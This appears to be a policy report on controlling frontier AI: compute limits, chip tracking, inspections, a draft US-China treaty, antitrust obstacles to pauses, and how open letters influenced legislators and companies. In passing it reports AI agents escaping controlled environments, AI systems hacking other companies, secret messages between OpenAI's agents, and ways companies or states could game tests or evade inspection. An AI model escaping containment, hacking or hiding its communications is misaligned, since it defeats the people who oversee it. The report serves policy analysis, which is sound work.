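Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the smallest group of chips worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If 16 chips are the right cut-off today, the equivalent cut-off in three years would be less than one chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

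Developers also put more computation into models after initial training. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, but this doesn't add to its training total. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. The draft treaty counts this as training, but much of the computation goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use of the model.

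In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, and that controlling training would therefore be enough. METR's finding about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress casts doubt on that assumption. Inspectors might now also have to check what finished models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to avoid.

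### Registers and location checks for chips

Governments can track advanced chips because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could therefore register each chip at the factory and track it until an inspector certifies its destruction.

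The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including its location and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

Finding chips that companies bought before the register existed is harder. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a hidden cluster and how long the cluster would take, on the same assumptions as before, to do a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations.

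| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A government could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million and break the limit in under two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing. But a training run a hundred times larger would take those chips more than three years. The low limit therefore keeps small-scale cheaters far from training the largest models, at least until algorithms improve.

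A location check can show whether a declared chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A skilled attacker might still extract the key and install it in a different machine.

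A chip's location does not show who is using it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US tightened its export controls in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Smuggling is also a problem. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government was investigating an AI chip executive for possible smuggling the same month.

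### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring electricity use, heat and network traffic, and installing tamper-proof cameras. The operator would also declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables.

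The slow cables would no longer limit AI training if researchers found a good way to train models across poorly connected chips, which is one reason the treaty would ban that research. Inspections are also difficult because a data centre may hold medical records or military plans, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors near them. The treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

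Chips that monitor themselves could make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions able to withstand covert tampering by a capable government, and they knew of no significant progress a year later. Until such chips exist, verification will require either having people on site or keeping the chips switched off.

### Evaluators inside the companies

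An embedded evaluator can notice things a power meter wouldn't show, such as a new training method or a warning that managers ignored. Anthropic has promised to let such evaluators in, and other industries have worked this way for decades. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a federal inspector is present.

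Those inspectors answer to the government, whereas a company that invites its own evaluators can restrict what they see, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. A law could prevent this by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and decide what they may examine. Such a law would not help with a secret government project, which would have no evaluators.

The draft treaty would have the US and China supply auditors to high-risk organisations. American companies would presumably object to Chinese officials auditing them, since anyone with the expertise to recognise a forbidden training method could also pass it on to China.

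### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Altman and Brockman would base their limits on superintelligence mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions.

On 22 November 2026, eight days before their essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, measured mainly on OpenAI's own computer code. The middle column converts them back into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, assuming natural logarithms.

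| Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would account for better algorithms, which improve the score even when the computation stays the same. A METR employee, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

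Pachocki admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and that reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity scores. Nobody knows the best possible score, and as models approach it, small improvements in score will bring larger leaps in ability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years.

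Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Comparison is still possible, since Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base on the same test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But a limit would give companies a reason to score badly. If the test used code, a company could train its base model on less code, stay within the limit and teach the model to program later. The test would therefore need many kinds of text. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that Pachocki has not specified what standard of monitoring developers would have to meet or how anyone would measure it.

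### A draft treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues combine most of these tools in their proposed treaty. The US and China would initially make up its Executive Council, each with a veto, and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work.

A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first submit all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Nobody could give an older model more than 10²³ operations of further training. This rule is necessary because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those already downloaded. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

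If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and meanwhile officials could search vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections of this kind a year. But every inspection needs the Council's unanimous approval, so China or the US could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The AI treaty would be much stronger with the same rule. As drafted, it would have to rely on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum.

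The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Scientists could not publish, fund or teach it. Governments would interview people who used to work in the field and track their jobs, which is more feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would probably be challenged in court on free speech grounds too.

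A country that broke the rules would first face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the agreement. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

These threats might work against a small country, but they are much less credible against the US or China, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to make less likely. The treaty would last only as long as both countries wanted it to, and inspections would mainly help by showing each country that the other was not cheating.

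### Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards breaks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from this system. Like uranium enrichment, frontier AI needs scarce equipment and large sites, and it has peaceful uses that countries want to keep.

But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which someone could make one, and that figure does not fall by two-thirds every year. Uranium is also easier to guard because stealing it reduces the stock, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged, and no seal on the building would reveal the theft.

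The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived failures, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite it. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single failure of an AI treaty could be fatal. The nuclear treaty was also easy for five countries to accept because it let them keep the weapons they already had, whereas an AI treaty would require the two leading countries to give up the most.

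### When slowing down together is illegal

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for a treaty, but doing so might break competition law. In the US, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train new models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output.

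Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe work. Governments have also pursued companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made the public less safe, whereas a pause in AI training is meant to protect the public, but AI companies would take a large legal risk by relying on that difference.

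A company can slow down alone or obey a law that slows everyone down, but an agreement among rivals to limit themselves raises legal difficulties. Amodei wants government support for such agreements, and Paulson and Rubin proposed a working group where rivals could lawfully discuss safety.

The Defense Production Act shows what a narrow exemption from competition law might look like. It gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a government-approved agreement, provided the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A version for AI could cover training dates and capability limits, exclude prices, and expire after a year unless the government renewed it. These limits would make it harder for companies to turn a safety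 agreement into a cartel.

### What the US and China have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

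Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the US-China AI dialogue, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's second round.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Even then, a government can't warn anyone about an attack that the company responsible hasn't noticed, as happened at first with the Hugging Face break-in.

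Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the talks, China promised greater cooperation on AI, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports, but it had threatened countermeasures that same week over the new American chip controls.

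None of these measures limits what either country may train or lets either inspect the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about small steps. Their staged plan for a full treaty starts with building confidence and sharing information, and they list AI hotlines among the measures governments could set up now.

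### Does enforcement need an intrusive central power?

The most serious objection to these measures is that they would require an authority with alarming powers. Under the draft treaty, officials would know where every large group of AI chips was, approve or refuse training runs, track researchers' jobs and decide which ideas scientists may publish. Two governments, one of them a one-party state, would control that authority. If the two agreed, they could amend the treaty for every other member. They would also judge whether an attack on a data centre had been justified.

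Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, they expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks such a system is likely to arrive soon, but for someone who doubts it, the treaty would definitely concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that might never happen.

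They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict exports and carry out extensive surveillance. That shows the treaty is feasible, but it will hardly reassure people who object to government surveillance. Their proposed safeguards are more useful: narrow legal powers, control shared between countries, and openness about how officials use their powers. The draft is weakest on shared control because countries outside the Council have no vote. Giving them one, and letting companies and researchers appeal to an independent court, would answer part of the objection but would slow decisions.

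A lighter system, with embedded evaluators and published test scores, would need far less power, but it would do little about a company that refused to take part or a government that trained models in secret.

How intrusive a full ban would be depends largely on how efficient algorithms become. As long as dangerous models need thousands of chips, inspectors can limit themselves to large data centres. If research continued until a home computer was enough, enforcing the ban would mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and would restrict research partly to avoid it. A ban lasting decades would probably require either restricting research or monitoring home computers, but people who find both unacceptable could still support a temporary slowdown.

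## What the letters have changed in public opinion, law and company conduct

Since 2023 the public has become more worried about AI, American legislators have proposed banning superintelligence, and AI companies have paused some of their work. A letter can be credited with one of these changes only if the change would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the letters, so all the evidence is indirect. It is strongest when a decision-maker cited a letter, weaker when a decision came soon after one, and weakest when later events merely match what a letter called for.

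Even a citation doesn't prove that a letter had influence, because an official who has already decided to hold a summit may quote the letter to justify it. Close timing doesn't prove influence either. The economists published *We Must Act Now* on 13 July 2026. House Democrats met the next day to discuss AI policy, and a senior aide told Guggenheim that jobs were among the three main topics, but the Democrats had almost certainly planned the meeting before the statement came out.

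### Public opinion

Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that FLI had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down. Axios thought the debate about the letter had deepened public unease and made it more normal to express strong fears about AI, which is close to what Max Tegmark said he had wanted.

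Surveys from that year fit this account. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it was still about half in 2025.

Both of the 2023 letters came out during those eight months, but OpenAI also released GPT-4, and ChatGPT spread through schools and offices. The increase is therefore consistent with an effect of the letters but doesn't establish one. Pew's question also covers worries about jobs and privacy, which people could have had without hearing about either letter.

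An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could show one group the extinction statement with its signatories, a second group the same statement without names, and a third group nothing. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the signatures. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were similar but used news headlines. Headlines about existential risk slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, but they gave those ratings straight after reading, so the effect may have faded within days. Publicity for the letters probably raised concern a little, but not enough to explain Pew's increase of 14 percentage points.

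### European and British leaders in 2023

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI Act answered the pause letter with a letter of their own. They shared some of FLI's concerns but disagreed with its more alarmist statements. Instead of backing a pause, they asked US president Joe Biden and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit on AI. They also promised to write rules for very powerful AI systems.

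Their letter was a reply to FLI's, so it would not have existed in that form without it. But EU governments had begun work on the rules before FLI's letter, adding general-purpose AI to their version of the act three months earlier, in December 2022.

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023 and proposed an international panel to assess AI's risks and benefits. Neither letter prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed in April 2021.

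There is better evidence that the letters influenced Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, his government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement and announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. But he had discussed existential threats with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and eight days is a short time to plan a summit. Most likely, Sunak was already leaning toward these steps, and the statement made them easier to defend because he could cite hundreds of experts rather than three executives whose companies sell AI.

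Axios credited the pause letter with helping to prompt both the safety commitments that the White House obtained from technology companies in 2023 and the rush by regulators from Europe to China to finish their rules. These steps followed the letter, but ChatGPT's popularity explains them at least as well.

### From a quotation to a bill

Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both of FLI's letters in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March 2026. In its findings he quoted the pause letter at length, including the request that governments "step in and institute a moratorium". He also reproduced the central wording of the Statement on Superintelligence.

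The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect consumers from higher electricity bills. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Neither letter had asked for a halt to data centre construction. Sanders also had other reasons to propose one. More than 100 local communities had already adopted moratoriums on data centres and 12 states were considering them, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). He would probably have introduced the bill without the letters, but they helped him present a pause as something the industry's own leaders had requested.

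By September, Sanders was using different evidence. On the 3rd, he and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites no open letter. Instead, the two described how AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies, and quoted secret messages between OpenAI's agents. They also reminded the three companies of their promises to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous. A company's own promise is probably more useful to a legislator than an outsider's letter, because the company can hardly call it unreasonable.

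Sanders's proposed ban is still the strongest evidence that FLI's superintelligence statement has had influence. In March he quoted a call for a prohibition, and in September he proposed one. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. But his ban would be permanent, whereas FLI's could end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The bill they introduced covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New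 Federal Agency*.

The second half of that definition resembles the one in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports almost the same wording for the bill. Sanders and Casar may therefore have taken the goal from a letter and part of the definition from a technical paper.

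### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither proposal had become law by early December. At the end of August, the data centre bill was still with the Senate committee that had received it in March, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). Two House committees had the companion bill, as LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows. The ban on superintelligence, introduced on 23 September, was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. Any of these bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

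Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the chances of a hearing. According to Guggenheim, many senior Democrats privately preferred in July to wait for that Congress before writing a law on frontier AI. But the party is divided. Frank Pallone, its senior member on the House energy committee, has called for a freeze on building data centres, while Josh Gottheimer wants to keep building them to stay ahead of China.

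The Associated Press found no consensus in December on what a law should contain. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch". Congress had not decided whether federal rules should override state laws. Donald Trump could also veto a ban, and supporters would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass it.

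Legislators who called for a ban that autumn were mostly responding to statements by individuals. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. Common Dreams reported that she was reacting to a social media post by Meta's Alexandr Wang. Sanders responded the same day, citing Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

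On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he quoted Hinton and Yoshua Bengio by name and cited polls and recent cyberattacks. Both scientists had signed several letters, but Sanders could have quoted them without any letter, because both had also given many interviews and Hinton had begun warning the public a few weeks before the extinction statement.

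Campaigners outside Congress want to go further than most legislators. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which is a much vaguer commitment than a ban.

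Some opponents of a ban now cite household costs. Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could lower costs for American families, and that banning it made no sense when politicians were worried about affordability. Supporters can answer that the Sanders and Casar proposal would leave existing products on the market, but its pause on advanced development would delay better ones.

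### The White House accord

Trump chose voluntary measures, and on 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under it, internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI at the executives' companies. Associated Press reported that the accord left room for later regulation but that Trump encouraged "self-policing". He has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, because he sees AI as vital to global competition and to the stock market. At the United Nations a week before the signing, he had rejected international control of AI.

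The accord came two months after *Pacing the Frontier* and 17 days after Amodei's first essay, so one or both may have contributed to it. The letter called for international tools to slow AI down, but the accord provides for audits of American companies, which is closer to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

The government had also begun to act before either text appeared. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reported that this pushed the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

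Incidents also influenced some legislators. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing cases of AI agents escaping controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The legislators gave the escapes as their reason, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone would be.

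### Why the companies paused

Semafor reported that Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also attributes OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its frontier development to the break-in. The table lists this pause and other steps from 2026. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports the delay to Anthropic's releases, and Phillips' *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reports its 14-day wait.

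| When | Company | Pause or delay | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI | Stopped training the model involved in the break-in and paused parts of its frontier development | The break-in |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Further failures of its own systems |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Pushed back its release schedule for frontier models | Safety concerns, shared by many staff |
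| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | Promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Time to study the model |

These reasons come mainly from the companies, which may prefer to credit their own judgment rather than outside pressure. But OpenAI's account of its first pause is easy to believe, because the pause began with an embarrassing security failure. There is much less reason to credit a letter. FLI had been asking companies to pause since 2023 without success, and *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask them to pause at all.

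The companies supported *Pacing the Frontier*, but they had also influenced it. On 4 June, almost two months before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. The Next Web observed that the employees built directly on that call. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so its endorsement was hardly independent.

There is better evidence that Amodei's September essay changed what a rival did. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he proposed that companies give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI soon made the same commitment. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Coincidence is unlikely, because OpenAI's promise matches a specific proposal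 that Amodei had just made. But he headed a leading competitor and had committed his own company first, which a petition's organisers can't do.

### Did development slow down?

For a few weeks in the summer, AI companies seemed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote on 19 August that the frontier looked "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. He compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

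The lull did not last, although in October Altman said that it was a good time to slow down and suggested that leading companies might soon announce a pact. Other technology executives told Khaleej Times that they saw little sign of a slowdown (*AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives*, 2026). The Washington Post reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement. On 1 December, the day after Amodei and Altman published their latest proposals, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

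Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding applies only to clearly defined tasks, according to e15's *Šéf Anthropicu volal po zbrzdění vývoje AI*.

METR was already doing this work when Amodei published his essay in September, so the doubling mostly happened before he called for a slowdown. The doubling shows how much slowing would be needed to make a difference, not that he failed to follow his own advice. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six still makes as much progress as it would have in 92 weeks at its old pace. Anthropic's six-week delay affected only one stage of training, so the company probably lost less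 progress than it would have by stopping completely.

Anthropic's pace is better compared with how fast it would have gone without the delay. If it would otherwise have started training in November, the delay did slow it down, even though it was moving faster than in 2025.

### Which letters got a response?

The three features most likely to matter are a specific request, signatures from inside the AI companies, and publication soon after an alarming incident.

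| Letter | Specific request? | Leaders of AI companies signed? | Soon after an incident? | Response | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | Few | No | Reply from European legislators; quotation in a Senate bill | Cited |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | Yes | No | Quotations by von der Leyen and Sunak | Cited |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Partly | Few | No | Quotation in a Senate bill, then a proposed ban | Cited, then followed |
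| *We Must Act Now*, July 2026 | No | Some | No | House Democrats' meeting the next day | Followed, but probably by coincidence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic | Weak, because OpenAI helped to write it |

The pause letter made a specific request, but no one did what it asked. The companies ignored it, European legislators used it to argue for a summit, and Sanders used it to argue for a freeze on data centres. The vague extinction statement was at least as useful to politicians because they could quote it in full and add their own policy proposals. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed *We Must Act Now* but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave the government no principle to pursue.

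Signatures from AI company employees attract attention. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that agreement among staff of bitter rivals was "striking". But employees' signatures don't commit their employer. Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Zuckerberg still argued in the Wall Street Journal against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions.

*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The timing probably helped the letter, because a warning about losing control is more persuasive when people have just seen an example. The letter also had insiders' signatures and made a moderate request. One case can't show whether the timing, the signatures or the request mattered most, or whether the break-in would have produced the same endorsements without a letter.

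Five letters are too few to test any of these explanations. Officials quoted three of the five. If three letters also share an irrelevant feature, such as being launched on the same day of the week, there is a one in ten chance that they are the same three officials quoted. With ten such features, the chance that at least one matches exactly by coincidence is about 65%.

The letters have also had different amounts of time to have an effect. The pause letter was three years old when Sanders quoted it in a bill, but the two letters from July 2026 were less than five months old in early December. We also don't know how many similar letters received no attention, and leaving them out makes letters in general look more influential than they are.
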